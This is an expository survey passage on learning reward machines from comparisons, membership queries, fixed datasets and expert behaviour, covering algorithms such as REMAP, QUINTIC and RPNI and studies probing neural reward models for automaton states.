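Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks. Four came from OfficeWorld, the setting of the coffee errand, and ten came from CraftWorld, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools in a certain order. They first had to repair the published reward machines for six of the CraftWorld tasks, because those machines allowed two conflicting transitions when two events happened at once.

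They ran the approximate version 100 times on each task. The teacher drew sequences with an average length of five and picked the labels uniformly at random. A learned machine counted as matching the true one if the two agreed on every sequence in a test set, which had about 35,000 sequences for eight of the tasks and between 1.4 and 24.6 million for the other six. On every task, the share of matching machines approached 100% as the teacher checked more sequences per proposal.

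Hsiung and colleagues also trained agents on the learned machines and measured regret, defined as how much less reward per step these agents earned than agents trained on the true machine. Regret fell to zero as the number of checked sequences grew. With exact equivalence queries, every run recovered the correct machine.

The teacher was a program, and no people took part. The program ran the true machine, so it never made a mistake and recognised every tie. It could also judge any sequence of labels, including sequences that no real environment would produce. With a noisy judge, establishing a single tie can take thousands of verdicts.

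### Ties determine the states

The teacher answers comparisons and also reveals the true output of every counterexample, so the results don't show that comparisons alone identify a reward machine. We can separate what the comparisons contribute from what the revealed outputs contribute.

Steps 2 to 4 of REMAP use only ties. The direction of a preference matters only in step 5, when the solver chooses the outputs. So all the machines the solver could return from a given table have the same states and transitions and differ only in their outputs, as Hsiung and colleagues prove.

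With unlimited data, too, the answers of a judge who only ever said "same" or "different" would determine all the states and transitions of the minimal machine. In this setting, two histories are equivalent exactly when every continuation, including the empty one, gives the same final output after both. Checking each continuation only requires knowing whether two sequences tie.

Preferences then give the order of the outputs but not their values. If the possible outputs are 0 and 1 and the machine uses both, the order is enough to identify them. If the possible outputs are 0, 1 and 5 and the machine uses two of them, the pair could be 0 and 1, 0 and 5, or 1 and 5, and only the teacher's numerical answers can show which. In general, if the judge never errs, comparisons of final outputs identify the minimal machine up to renaming its states and applying a strictly increasing function to its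 outputs.

A learner that needs only the states and the ranking doesn't need numerical answers. To check a proposed machine on a random sequence, it finds the state in which the sequence ends and compares the sequence with the history that represents that state in the table. If they don't tie, the sequence is a counterexample. Any machine that fits this comparison result as well as the earlier ones must have more states, so the learner can find at most n − 1 counterexamples this way. The approximate version of REMAP could therefore run on comparisons alone.

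It would still depend on exact ties, which are hard for a person to give. Someone with a slight preference for shorter runs would never call two runs of different lengths equal. The table would then keep adding new variables, even if the rest of the person's rule were simple.

### Why summed rewards are harder

REMAP's teacher compares runs by their final outputs, not their returns. "Key, door" and "key, door, nothing" both have return 1, but the teacher prefers the first because its last step gave a reward. This kind of comparison suits a judge who sorts runs into ordered classes, such as safe, risky and dangerous, but not one who adds up the rewards along the way.

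REMAP might never finish if a judge who compares returns answered its questions. The return of "key, door" is 1, and each further "door" adds 1. Once "key, door" was in the table, each further "door" would produce a new variable and a new row, so the table would never close. Two memory states are enough to determine the rewards, but the table would have to track the running total, which no finite number of states can hold.

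The table should therefore contain the rewards of single steps. With Bradley–Terry noise, comparing a trajectory with the same trajectory minus its last step gives the last step's reward up to scale, as before. L* can use these rewards directly, but each entry needs many verdicts. A judge who never errs reveals only whether the last reward is positive, negative or zero.

To decide whether two steps give the same reward, the learner then has to combine several comparisons. For label a after history x and label b after history y,

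R(xa) − R(yb) = [G(xa) − G(yb)] − [G(x) − G(y)].

If xa beats yb and x doesn't beat y, then a gives a larger reward after x than b does after y. If both pairs tie, the rewards are equal. But if xa beats yb and x also beats y, both brackets are positive, and their difference could be positive, negative or zero. Comparing xa with x and yb with y may still help, because it shows whether each reward is positive or negative, and a positive reward is larger than a negative one. If both rewards have the same sign, these comparisons don't show which is larger.

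This happens when the learner asks whether the second passage through the door is worth as much as the first. "Key, door, door" beats "key, door", which beats "key", so both rewards are positive, but no comparison can determine whether they are equal. Suppose one person values every passage at 1, while another values the first at 1 and each later one at 1.5. Both prefer the run with more successful passages and call it a tie if the runs have the same number, so if they never err, they agree on every pair of runs.

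The second person's rewards need three memory states, for no key, an unused key and a used key. Error-free comparisons of returns therefore don't even determine how many states the minimal machine has. A little noise in the comparisons would be enough to tell the two people's rewards apart. With β = 1, the first person prefers "key, door, door" to "key, door" 73% of the time, and the second person does 82% of the time.

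### Guessing which rewards are equal

*Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) extends REMAP to summed rewards with an algorithm called QUINTIC. When the comparisons don't settle whether two rewards are equal, QUINTIC guesses. It uses a solver to find values that fit all the recorded comparisons and make as many of the undecided pairs equal as possible, because more equal entries usually mean fewer states. It then completes the table and proposes a machine, much as REMAP does. If the guess fails, it goes back and tries another.

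A wrong guess could lead to an endless series of further guesses and larger tables. QUINTIC therefore limits the number of guesses in a series, and raises the limit only after every shorter series has failed. Hsiung and colleagues prove that this search is complete and finds the minimal machine.

The learner might first guess that the person who values later passages at 1.5 values all passages equally. No comparison can refute this guess, so the learner needs an equivalence query to find the error. The teacher responds with a counterexample and either its true return or, in a weaker version, only the fact that the proposed return is wrong. When rewards are summed, comparisons can narrow the search, but the learner also needs the answers to equivalence queries to identify the machine.

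QUINTIC learned all 25 machines it was tested on. The tests covered four ways of scoring a sequence: the sum of its outputs, their discounted sum, their product and the final output alone. Scoring by the final output never left a pair undecided, but discounted sums sometimes left more than a thousand pairs undecided at once. QUINTIC usually needed no more than 50 guesses, even for the hard machines, but the solver could take a long time on each guess. On average, QUINTIC also asked for at least as many comparisons as REMAP, partly because wrong guesses made the table grow. Without the limit on successive guesses, the search never ended for some machines scored by products.

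### Mixing comparisons with yes-or-no questions

One could also ask people whether a single trajectory is acceptable. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) lets the learner choose between such membership queries and comparisons. The learned machines only accept or reject a trajectory, but the judge may also prefer one acceptable trajectory to another, or be unable to compare two. The only requirement is that the judge never prefers an unacceptable trajectory to an acceptable one.

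This is more realistic than REMAP's rule that a preference always means a different output, but each comparison reveals less. If the judge prefers w to w′, the learner can rule out only the machines that accept w′ and reject w. A machine that accepts everything and one that rejects everything both fit every possible comparison, so the learner always needs some membership queries or other direct information.

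The learner uses a logic solver to find small machines that fit the answers so far, then looks for a membership query and a comparison that would each rule out many of them. It chooses between the two based on their costs and how useful each kind of question has been. In one experiment, a simulated user taught a robot to dry off before going to a recharging tile if it had crossed water. Shah and colleagues set the cost of a comparison at 1 and repeatedly doubled the cost of a membership query. Their learner needed about two extra comparisons for each membership query it avoided. L* needed 11 membership queries to learn the same rule, and their learner needed fewer when a membership query cost four times as much as a comparison.

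The number of comparisons used per membership query saved varied widely across the Tomita languages, a standard set of seven small automata. Shah and colleagues designed an informative preference order for these languages by hand. The table gives averages for three of the languages when one membership query counted as much as eight comparisons. The last column gives this ratio.

| Language | Membership queries, used alone | Membership queries, mixed method | Comparisons | Comparisons per query saved |
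|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 12.1 |

For language 7, the method used more than eight comparisons for each query they replaced. It starts without a measure of how informative the judge's preferences will be, so it can use many comparisons before that becomes clear.

Shah and colleagues also allow for some wrong answers. A judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must have made a mistake, because no consistent order of preference contains such a cycle. A judge who prefers a run they reject elsewhere to one they accept must also have made a mistake, because no machine fits those answers. In either case, the learner drops conflicting answers and asks more questions. The number of questions grew as Shah and colleagues raised the error rate. The learner can't detect a wrong answer that contradicts no other answer,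 so they suggest a final round of redundant questions to test the learned machine.

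## Finding a machine that fits fixed data

Many learners can't get new comparisons because their data was collected before learning began. They have to find a reward machine that fits this data, and they usually choose the smallest one that does.

Suppose the learner knows the reward of every step in the data, as it would if people had compared enough unfinished runs. The data then form a tree, with a node for each history and a branch for each label that followed it. This tree is a reward machine that fits the data, but it has no transitions for runs that leave the tree, so the learner has to merge nodes to predict rewards for those runs. Xu and colleagues use the term "passive learning" for the search for the smallest machine that fits a finite dataset, in contrast to Angluin's active learning.

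### Why the search is hard

In 1978 E. Mark Gold proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some machine with at most k states fits a given dataset. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf point out in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (2022) that his proof was about Mealy machines, although people usually cite it for automata that accept or reject a sequence. They found flaws in the published adaptations of the proof and gave a correct one for automata with two labels. Reward machines are Mealy machines, so Gold's original result covers them.

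The problem stays NP-hard even if the data consist of one long run with a reward at every step. For accept-or-reject automata, Pitt and Warmuth showed in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an automaton whose size is at most a fixed power of the smallest possible size. Comparisons don't make the problem easier. If a dataset compares every run with its own first part often enough, it reveals the reward of each step, and fitting a machine to those rewards is Gold's problem.

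To find the smallest machine that fits the data, Xu and colleagues use a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, they write a formula that has a solution exactly when some machine with k states fits the data, and they stop at the first k whose formula has a solution. They report that this doesn't scale to large problems, and for those they merge states one pair at a time.

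### Merging states one pair at a time

The best-known merging algorithm is RPNI, which Oncina and García published in 1992. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes it with colours. Red states are ones the algorithm has decided to keep, and blue states are the next candidates for merging. Adapted to reward machines, it works as follows:

1. Build the tree. Colour the start state red and its successors blue.
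2. Try to merge a blue state with a red one. If a label now leads to two different states, merge those as well, and continue until every label leads to one state.
3. If the merged states would have to give two different rewards for the same label, undo the merge and try the next red state. If no red state works, colour the blue state red.
4. Colour the uncoloured successors of red states blue, and go back to step 2 until no blue states are left.

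The algorithm never reconsiders a merge it has kept, so its running time is polynomial. Here is a dataset from the building, with only the labels "key" and "door":

| Run | Rewards |
|---|---|
| door, door | 0, 0 |
| key, door, door | 0, 1, 1 |
| key, key, door | 0, 0, 1 |

The state after "key" can't merge with the start state, because "door" gives 1 after "key" and 0 from the start state, so the state after "key" turns red. The state after "door" conflicts with the new red state but merges with the start state. The states after "key, door" and "key, key" both give 1 for "door", so they conflict with the start state and merge with the state after "key". This leaves the correct two-state machine.

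Adding more correct runs can't change this result, because a correct merge never conflicts with correct data. A dataset that guarantees this result is called a characteristic sample. According to *Constructing deterministic ω-automata from examples by an extension of the RPNI algorithm* (2021), every set of sequences that a finite automaton can recognise has a characteristic sample of polynomial size, and RPNI returns the minimal automaton from any correct dataset that includes that sample.

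In *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025) give a sufficient condition for reward machines. It holds when the data visit every state, use every transition, and contain conflicting rewards for any two histories that reach different states. They note that this condition is stronger than the algorithm needs. For example, the three runs above are enough, even though they don't meet the condition because no label follows "door, door".

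A learner can't check whether its data contain a characteristic sample, because that depends on the true machine. If the key snapped after two uses, the rewards on the three runs would be the same, and RPNI would return the same two-state machine without any warning.

### How a wrong merge happens

RPNI merges two states when it finds no conflict between them, but the reason may be that the data never tested them with the same label. Suppose the building also has a hatch, which gives 1 to an agent with a key and 0 to an agent without one, just like the door. The data are:

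| Run | Rewards |
|---|---|
| door | 0 |
| left key, hatch | 0, 1 |
| right key, door | 0, 1 |
| nothing, hatch | 0, 0 |
| nothing, door | 0, 0 |

Two states are enough for these runs, but the algorithm ends up with three if it starts with "left key". No run tries the hatch from the start state, so "left key" doesn't conflict with the start state and the two merge. The machine now wrongly gives 1 for going straight to the hatch. "Right key" conflicts with the start state over the door and turns red. Because of the wrong merge, "nothing" then conflicts with the start state over the hatch. It also conflicts with "right key" over the door, so it becomes a third state.

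A variant called evidence-driven state merging avoids this mistake by starting with the merge supported by the most matching data. It first merges "nothing" with the start state, because both give 0 for the door, while "left key" has no label in common with either red state. That merge implies that the hatch gives 0 without a key, so "left key" can then merge only with "right key". *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* reports that researchers consider this variant the state of the art for passive learning of automata. When no candidate merge has any matching data, however, its choice is also a guess.

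*An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (2016) explains that no fast merging rule is likely to find the smallest machine every time, because that would solve an NP-complete problem. Xu and colleagues' method is no longer guaranteed to learn an optimal policy when merging replaces the SAT solver, but their agents still learned optimal policies in the experiments.

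The merging algorithm of Wu and colleagues can be much faster than other methods. On a 4 by 4 grid with a four-stage task, it took 3.9 seconds, while a method based on integer programming took about 5,500 seconds and one based on hidden Markov models took more than 6,000. On a 5 by 5 grid with five stages, merging took 56 seconds and the other two methods ran out of time.

### Learning from an expert's behaviour

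Shehab and colleagues also use a SAT solver, but their data are an expert's actions, with no rewards or comparisons. The expert knows its own memory state and maximises the total discounted reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, so it takes every action some of the time and better actions more often. The learner sees where the expert is, which labels have occurred, and how likely each action is after each label history up to some length, called the depth.

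Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if the best policies for both give the same action probabilities in every environment state after every attainable label history. Machines that always give the same rewards are policy-equivalent. The converse is false, because discounted reward shifting changes the rewards but not the best policy.

The expert's choice depends only on its place and its memory state. So if it acts differently in the same place after two label histories, the histories must have led to different memory states. In our building, an agent in the hall would usually head for a key room if it had no key and for the door if it had one, so its behaviour in the hall is enough to tell the two histories apart. The expert's action probabilities already reflect what can happen later, so this test doesn't need runs that continue to the door, as a comparison test does.

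To find a machine with n states, Shehab and colleagues give the solver a yes-or-no variable b(i, k, j) for every pair of states i and j and every label k. It is true if label k leads from state i to state j. The solver has to satisfy these conditions:

- Each label leads from each state to exactly one next state.
- If two histories must reach different states, the paths that they trace from the start state end in different states.
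- Optionally, if a label leads into a state, repeating the label leaves the machine there.

The optional condition suits tasks in which the time spent on a stage doesn't matter. It would rule out a key that snaps after two uses, because modelling that key requires "door, door" to pass through two different states. The learner starts with n = 1 and adds a state whenever the solver finds no solution. Once it has the transitions, a standard method for learning rewards from behaviour finds rewards that make the expert's policy optimal.

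### How much behaviour is enough

There are infinitely many histories, but Shehab and colleagues prove that a depth of

|S| × u_max²

is sufficient, where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is an upper bound on the number of memory states. The proof cuts out loops, like the earlier bound on runs that separate two machines. Suppose a candidate machine wrongly sends two long histories to the same state. Cutting out the loops shortens each to at most |S| × u_max² labels without changing its final place, true state or candidate state. The expert still acts differently after the shorter histories, and the candidate still merges them, so the mistake was already visible at the sufficient depth.

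Their four examples needed far less. The table compares the depth they used with the one that the formula gives.

| Task | Environment states | Depth used | Sufficient depth | Machines found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patrol four rooms | 16 | 6 | 256 | 6, all renamings |
| patrol with a hallway | 9 | 9 | 144 | renamings only |
| stack blocks in three arrangements | 60 | 9 | 540 | 2, both renamings |
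| stack blocks, avoid one arrangement (four states) | 60 | 8 | 960 | more than 1,000 |

In the patrol task, a robot has to visit rooms A, B, C and D in order, which takes four memory states. The solver found six machines, which differ only in how they name the three states after the start state (3 × 2 × 1 = 6). The optional condition reduced the number of pairs of histories to separate from 168,341 to 7,264. Adding a hallway made longer histories necessary, because the shortest history that reaches the last memory state grew from three labels to five.

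The examples assume that the learner knows the expert's action probabilities exactly. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), the published version of this work, extends the results to expert demonstrations and applies the method to a robotic arm and to data from experiments with mice.

### Two endings that look the same

In the fourth example, a robot has to stack blocks in arrangement a and then in arrangement b without passing through arrangement d. If it succeeds, it gets a reward of 1 at every step forever. If it passes through d, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing. The true machine has separate memory states for success and failure.

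The expert's behaviour can't distinguish success from failure. Every action earns 1 after success and 0 after failure, so no action is better than another in either case, and the expert acts completely at random in both. When four states are allowed, the data don't determine how to use the fourth, so more than 1,000 machines fit. With three states, the solver finds one machine, up to renaming the states, and it merges success with failure.

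A single final state can be enough because of reward shifting. The experiment uses a discount factor of 0.9. If we set Φ = 10 for the success state and 0 elsewhere, the reward for each step after success becomes 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, and the reward for the step that completes the task rises by 9. Both final states then give 0 reward for every label, so we can merge them. The robot now gets its whole reward for success when it completes the task, and the discounted total over any endless run stays the same.

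We can work out from the earlier results whether comparisons could separate the two endings. If people judge endless runs by discounted totals, comparisons can't separate them either, because of the same shift. If people add up rewards without discounting and can compare unfinished runs, comparisons can easily separate them. One more step adds 1 after success and 0 after failure, so people prefer the longer run with log-odds β after success and have no preference after failure.

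Runs of equal length are also enough to rule out the three-state machine. Write "other" for any arrangement except a, b and d, and take these two comparisons:

- "a, other, b, other" against "a, other, other, b"
- "a, other, d, other" against "a, other, other, d"

Succeeding one step sooner earns one more reward of 1, so the first run of the top pair wins with log-odds β. Failing one step sooner doesn't change the return, so the other pair ties. In the three-state machine, moving either ending one step sooner replaces one "other" step before the end with one after it. This changes the return by the same amount in both pairs, so the machine can't produce a win in one and a tie in the other.

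### When the labels are unknown too

So far the learner has known which label each place produces. Shehab and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2026, so the learner observes only the expert's places and action probabilities. The solver uses extra variables to assign a label to each place, and it finds the labels and transitions together. The same depth, |S| × u_max², is sufficient.

With histories of up to nine steps, the patrol task gave 36 solutions. These combined the six possible orders of the memory states with six orders of the labels, so every solution was correct up to renaming the states and labels. A warehouse task, in which a robot picks up and drops off goods while avoiding a danger zone, gave 12 solutions, which were also all correct up to renaming.

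At this depth, the patrol task produced 414 million pairs of histories to separate, or about 25 gigabytes of data, so Shehab and colleagues gave the solver only a sample. They also tested an algorithm that chooses the pairs. It starts from the 1,152 machines that fit all histories of up to six steps and looks for pairs of longer histories that about half the candidates merge and half separate. It then checks how the expert acts after each history. By depth 13, using about 292,000 pairs, only the 36 correct solutions remained in 96.6% of trials. With randomly chosen pairs, an average of 378 candidates remained.

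This halving rule could also choose comparisons, but it needs an initial list of candidate machines and an expert or judge who can still answer questions.

### Using comparisons in the encoding

Shehab and colleagues don't use comparisons, but their encoding can take them with two changes. The derivation is ours.

The first change is to use the earlier merging test to find pairs of histories that must reach different states. Histories x and y are such a pair if, for some continuations z and z′, the log-odds of xz against xz′ differ from those of yz against yz′. These pairs can replace the ones that came from the expert's behaviour, and the solver's conditions keep the same form. If the dataset doesn't compare xz with xz′ directly, a chain of comparisons linking them is enough.

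These conditions are not enough. In the four block-stacking runs above, "a, other, b" and "a, other, d" share only one continuation, so the rule doesn't separate them. Yet we saw that no rewards make the three-state machine fit. The learner therefore also has to check that suitable rewards exist.

Given a set of transitions, let N_w(u, a) be the number of times that run w reads label a in memory state u. Each compared pair w and w′ gives one linear equation for the unknown rewards:

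Σ (N_w(u, a) − N_w′(u, a)) r(u, a) = (log-odds of w against w′)/β,

where the sum runs over all states and labels. If the equations have no solution, the learner rules out these transitions and asks the solver for others. A merging algorithm could use the same check by keeping a merge only if the equations still have a solution. Solving linear equations takes polynomial time, so merging would stay fast even though the data contain only totals.

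With real verdicts, the log-odds are estimates, and a single false difference can force the solver to add a state that isn't there. The patrol task has 7,264 pairs, each requiring a test, so the learner should accept only differences of at least 4.5 standard errors to keep the chance of any false split below 5%. For a difference of 0.1 in log-odds to reach that threshold, each pair of runs needs about 16,200 comparisons. The equations also need some tolerance for estimation error.

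### Is the smallest machine the right one?

One argument for choosing the smallest machine is that there are few small machines, so a small machine is unlikely to fit a lot of data by accident. With four labels and rewards of 0 or 1, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible tables for a machine with two memory states. A machine that is wrong on more than 1% of runs fits N independent random runs with probability below 0.99ᴺ. After about 1,400 runs, the chance that any two-state machine with that error rate still fits is below 5%. For ten states, the same argument needs about 12,200 runs. The argument assumes error-free rewards and applies only to mistakes on runs like those in the data.

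Choosing the smallest machine also ensures that the learner eventually settles on one machine. Xu and colleagues infer a new machine whenever a run contradicts the current one. As data accumulate, the smallest machine that fits may grow but never shrink, and it is never larger than the true one, which always fits. If the possible rewards form a finite set, there are finitely many machines up to that size. The learner never returns to a machine it has ruled out, so it can change machines only finitely many times.

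But a machine that predicts every reward may not record enough for an agent to choose its actions well. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that sees only which room it is in. It earns a reward by finding a key, using it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sitting on a sofa elsewhere. The smallest reward machine that predicts every reward correctly has two states, which track whether the agent has visited the toilet. But an agent in the corridor also needs to know whether it has the key, which it can't work out from the room and the memory state.

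Icarte et al. (2019), in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore search for a machine that divides the task into parts whose best memoryless policies together form an optimal policy, rather than the smallest one. Wu and colleagues keep the smallest reward machine and learn a second machine, also as small as possible, to predict what the agent will see next. In their example, this second machine keeps track of the key. Their method works only in deterministic environments.

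This is a good reason not to plan with the smallest reward machine alone when the agent can't see everything. It is a weaker objection if the goal is to learn what a judge rewards, since the key matters here only because of the lock. Ignoring the environment's memory can also make the reward machine harder to read. In a 25 by 25 grid, Wu and colleagues learned a reward machine with two states when they accounted for the environment's memory. Without that step, the reward machine had 15 states when learned from 10,000 recorded runs and 218 when learned from 1,000, and most of those states had nothing to do with the reward.

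Comparisons raise a more basic difficulty because, under the Bradley–Terry model, any pattern of verdicts is possible, however unlikely. A one-state machine that gives no rewards is therefore consistent with every finite dataset, and it is always the smallest. A learner with noisy comparisons has to weigh a machine's size against how well it predicts the verdicts.

Bayesian methods give each machine a prior probability, usually lower for larger machines, and update it with the data. Topper and co-authors took this approach in 2024 to infer reward machines from an expert's behaviour. Suppose the prior odds are nine to one that the right key lasts forever rather than snapping after one use. With β = 1, "right key, door, door" should be preferred to "right key, door" 73% of the time if the key lasts and 50% if it snaps. If 20 verdicts on this pair split evenly, the probability that the key snaps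 rises from 10% to 55%. Another 20 with the same split raise it to 93%. At 55%, naming only one machine would hide the uncertainty, while a learner that kept both could avoid relying on a second use of the key.

The prior matters most when more than one table fits the data. In the fourth block-stacking example, more than 1,000 four-state tables fit the expert's behaviour, but only two three-state tables do, and those two are renamings of each other. If the prior gave every table the same probability, four-state tables would get more than 99% of the posterior probability, simply because there are more ways to write down a larger machine.

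## Whether trained neural networks come to hold the recoverable states

The algorithms described so far return a reward machine as a table, but most history-dependent reward models are neural networks, whose memory is a list of numbers that can vary continuously. In a recurrent network, this list is called the hidden vector. At each step, the network computes a new hidden vector from the old one and the latest label, then uses it to compute the reward. No part of the vector is marked as representing a state such as "has key", so even if the network predicts every judgment correctly, it takes further work to find out whether its memory matches the states of a reward machine.

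### Reading states from a hidden vector

A network holds the states of the minimal machine if a fixed rule, called a probe or decoder, can compute the machine's current state from the network's hidden vector. Several vectors may represent the same state. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) allows for networks in which the vectors for a state keep changing while the decoded state stays the same. The names of the states don't matter, because researchers supply them when they train the probe.

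If a recurrent network gives the correct reward after every history, inequivalent histories must leave different memory vectors, as in any correct reward machine. Each vector therefore belongs to only one state of the minimal machine, so a decoder from vectors to states must exist. But the decoder may be complicated, and researchers usually try only a linear probe, which scores each state by a weighted sum of the vector's entries and picks the state with the highest score. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) cautions that such a probe can't rule out other encodings.

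A probe should look only for distinctions that the training data can reveal. In the building with the key and the door, the data can't reveal which room the key came from, so a low score on a probe for it doesn't indicate a fault in the network. The same is true of whether a reward is owed, if people compared only finished runs, and of whether the right key works, if no run could test it.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) defines recovery by a model's outputs, without reference to hidden vectors. A model recovers an automaton if it gives positive probability to exactly the sequences that the automaton allows. The counterpart for a reward model is to predict the correct return for every label sequence. This definition also suits transformers, which have access to earlier labels at every step and so don't have to carry the state forward in one vector.

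A machine can also be extracted from a trained network. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) does this with Angluin's L*, using the network as the teacher. A reward network can answer any query without noise, so this step needs no further human verdicts. However, the extracted machine describes the network, including any errors in the network's model of the judge.

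### Networks that merge too much

In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to recognise about 500 regular languages, using 1,000 accepted and rejected sequences for each. They then trained probes for the states of each language's minimal automaton, which had up to 14 states. The probes weren't very accurate, especially on larger automata, and nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones.

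The probe's accuracy rose when Michalenko and colleagues merged a few states that it confused. Merging any states makes a probe's task easier, but these merges helped more than random ones. In an automaton for simple email addresses, for example, they merged two states in which the automaton reads a run of letters from a to d, at different places in the address.

No two states of a minimal automaton are equivalent, so a network that recognised the language perfectly would have to distinguish them all. Michalenko and colleagues required their networks to reach only a certain level of accuracy. Even an oversized nonlinear probe never fitted its training data perfectly, which suggests that the networks had lost some of the distinctions between states.

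In a more successful case, *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) follows a recurrent network as it learns parity, which is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. During training, the hidden vectors of different histories moved together and merged. All 103,460 pairs of histories that merged agreed on every possible future output.

The paper argues that the learned automaton must match the true one if the training data contain every sequence with no more labels than the true automaton has states. Those sequences may be too short, because two automata with three states each can agree on every sequence of up to three labels and differ on a sequence of four.

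### Recurrent reward models trained on returns

Early and colleagues trained recurrent reward models on the returns of whole trajectories. A program calculated the returns from a known rule, and the models received no comparisons. In four of the five tasks, an agent moves around a square and earns rewards in a treasure zone:

- In Timer, the treasure costs 1 per step for the first 50 steps and pays 1 per step afterwards.
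- In Moving, the treasure zone slides left and right.
- In Key, the treasure pays only after the agent has visited a key zone.
- In Charger, the treasure pays more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone.

In the fifth task, Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off and hover. Key needs two memory states, while Timer, Charger and Lunar Lander need 51 each by our count. Early and colleagues gave all the recurrent networks a hidden vector of two numbers so that they could plot it.

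They compared a memoryless network with three recurrent ones. The first recurrent network predicts the return from its final hidden vector. The second predicts a reward at every step and adds them up. The third does the same but also uses the current input directly when it computes the reward, which leaves the hidden vector free to store the past. These are the mean squared errors on Key:

| Network | Return | Reward of a single step |
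|---|---|---|
| memoryless | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| return from the final vector | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| sum of step rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| sum of step rewards, with direct input | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The network that predicts the return from its final vector predicted returns most accurately, but it was hardly better than the memoryless network at predicting single rewards. Early and colleagues calculated its step rewards by subtracting successive predictions of the return. The network was trained only on its prediction for the complete run, so its earlier predictions were almost unconstrained. This is the same ambiguity that allows reward to be moved between steps of a run without changing the total. The other two recurrent networks also learned from totals, so their more accurate step rewards must be partly due to their design.

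The plots showed that the network with direct input had learned much of the intended memory. For Timer, the network arranged time along a curve, with few points near step 50, where the reward changes sign. For Lunar Lander, it clearly separated the time before 50 steps on the pad from the time after. For Charger, the hidden vector tracked the charge on test trajectories.

In the Key task, the network separated "no key" from "has key", but it also split each group by which of two zones the agent had started in. The reward doesn't depend on the starting zone, so the network stored more than the minimal machine needs. A probe can merge the extra groups, so they don't count against recovery, but they show that a network's memory may contain distinctions the judge doesn't make. The evidence is limited because Early and colleagues judged the plots by eye and showed only the best of the trained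 networks for each task.

The learned memory was good enough to train agents, which received both the predicted rewards and the hidden vector. Agents trained with the direct-input network came closest overall in performance to agents given the true rewards and the true hidden state. They outperformed those agents on Timer and Lunar Lander, and in Lunar Lander only this network reliably produced agents that hovered. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned memory was easier to use than the true one, and that some errors in the reward may have helped.

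### Attention and real human comparisons

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained a history-dependent reward model on real human comparisons. The researchers themselves compared between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips per task. The model is a transformer that gives each step a reward rₜ, based on the clip so far, and a weight wₜ, based on the whole clip. It applies the Bradley–Terry model to the weighted sum Σ wₜrₜ.

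On four maze tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, agents trained with the transformer scored 49 on average, compared with 24 for a recurrent model like that of Early and colleagues, 20 for a memoryless model and 59 for the task's own reward. On robot-arm tasks, the recurrent model did slightly worse than the memoryless one (69 against 73). A one-legged robot trained with the transformer on 300 comparisons also learned to do double backflips. The memoryless model failed at this because a reward for double backflips has to depend on the number of rotations so far.

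These results show that history can help, but they don't identify a judge's memory states. The transformer also did well when a program judged the clips by a memoryless reward, so its success isn't evidence that a judge has a memory. Kim and colleagues found that the weights jumped at important moments, such as when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. But a high reward with a low weight can contribute as much to the sum as a low reward with a high weight, so the weights are hard to interpret on their own.

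The model's memory is also limited, because when it rewards an agent it receives only the last H steps, where H is the length of the training clips. If the agent picked up a key before those steps, the model may be unable to detect that the agent has one.

### Preferences from a known automaton

*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez et al., 2025) replaces the human judge with a known automaton. In one of its tasks, an agent has to get a key, use it to take a sword from a chest, pick up a shield and then fight a dragon. The automaton tracks which of these subgoals the agent has completed. A program picks the trajectory that has completed more of them in the right order, and breaks ties by the distance to the next subgoal.

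The learned reward function here takes the automaton's current state as an input, along with the environment state and the action. The network is given the memory and only has to learn what reward to assign to each combination of inputs. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a network can recover the memory, although the known memory and comparison data would otherwise suit such a test. In six environments, agents trained this way often learned more efficiently than agents with handwritten rewards or a reward machine.

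Alinejad and colleagues prove that their method finds a nearly optimal policy. The proof assumes that the learned returns are close to the true ones on most trajectories, that the reward function can express the right ordering, and that the agent keeps exploring. The first assumption is strong because the network is trained only on which trajectory is better. Multiplying all the learned returns by ten would preserve every preference but could move them far from the true returns. The guarantee covers the policy, not the memory, which the method never has to infer.

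### Hidden automata and trained agents

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tested directly whether training makes a network hold the states of a known automaton. In each episode, an automaton reads a sequence of symbols. At each step, the agent picks the symbol with probability ½, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the automaton's state. It gets a reward of 1 if the automaton finishes in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

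Allchin made three measurements:

1. The agent's success rate, divided by the best possible rate. Because the automaton is known, one can calculate the best rate exactly by working backwards from the last step.
2. The accuracy of a linear probe for the current state. Allchin reports how far it exceeds the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. This excess is the probe gap.
3. A supervised ceiling, which is the accuracy of the same kind of network when it is trained directly to predict the state.

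The main network was a GRU, a type of recurrent network. With supervised training, it scored 100%, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. When agents with this network failed to learn the state from reward, the cause was therefore not a lack of network capacity.

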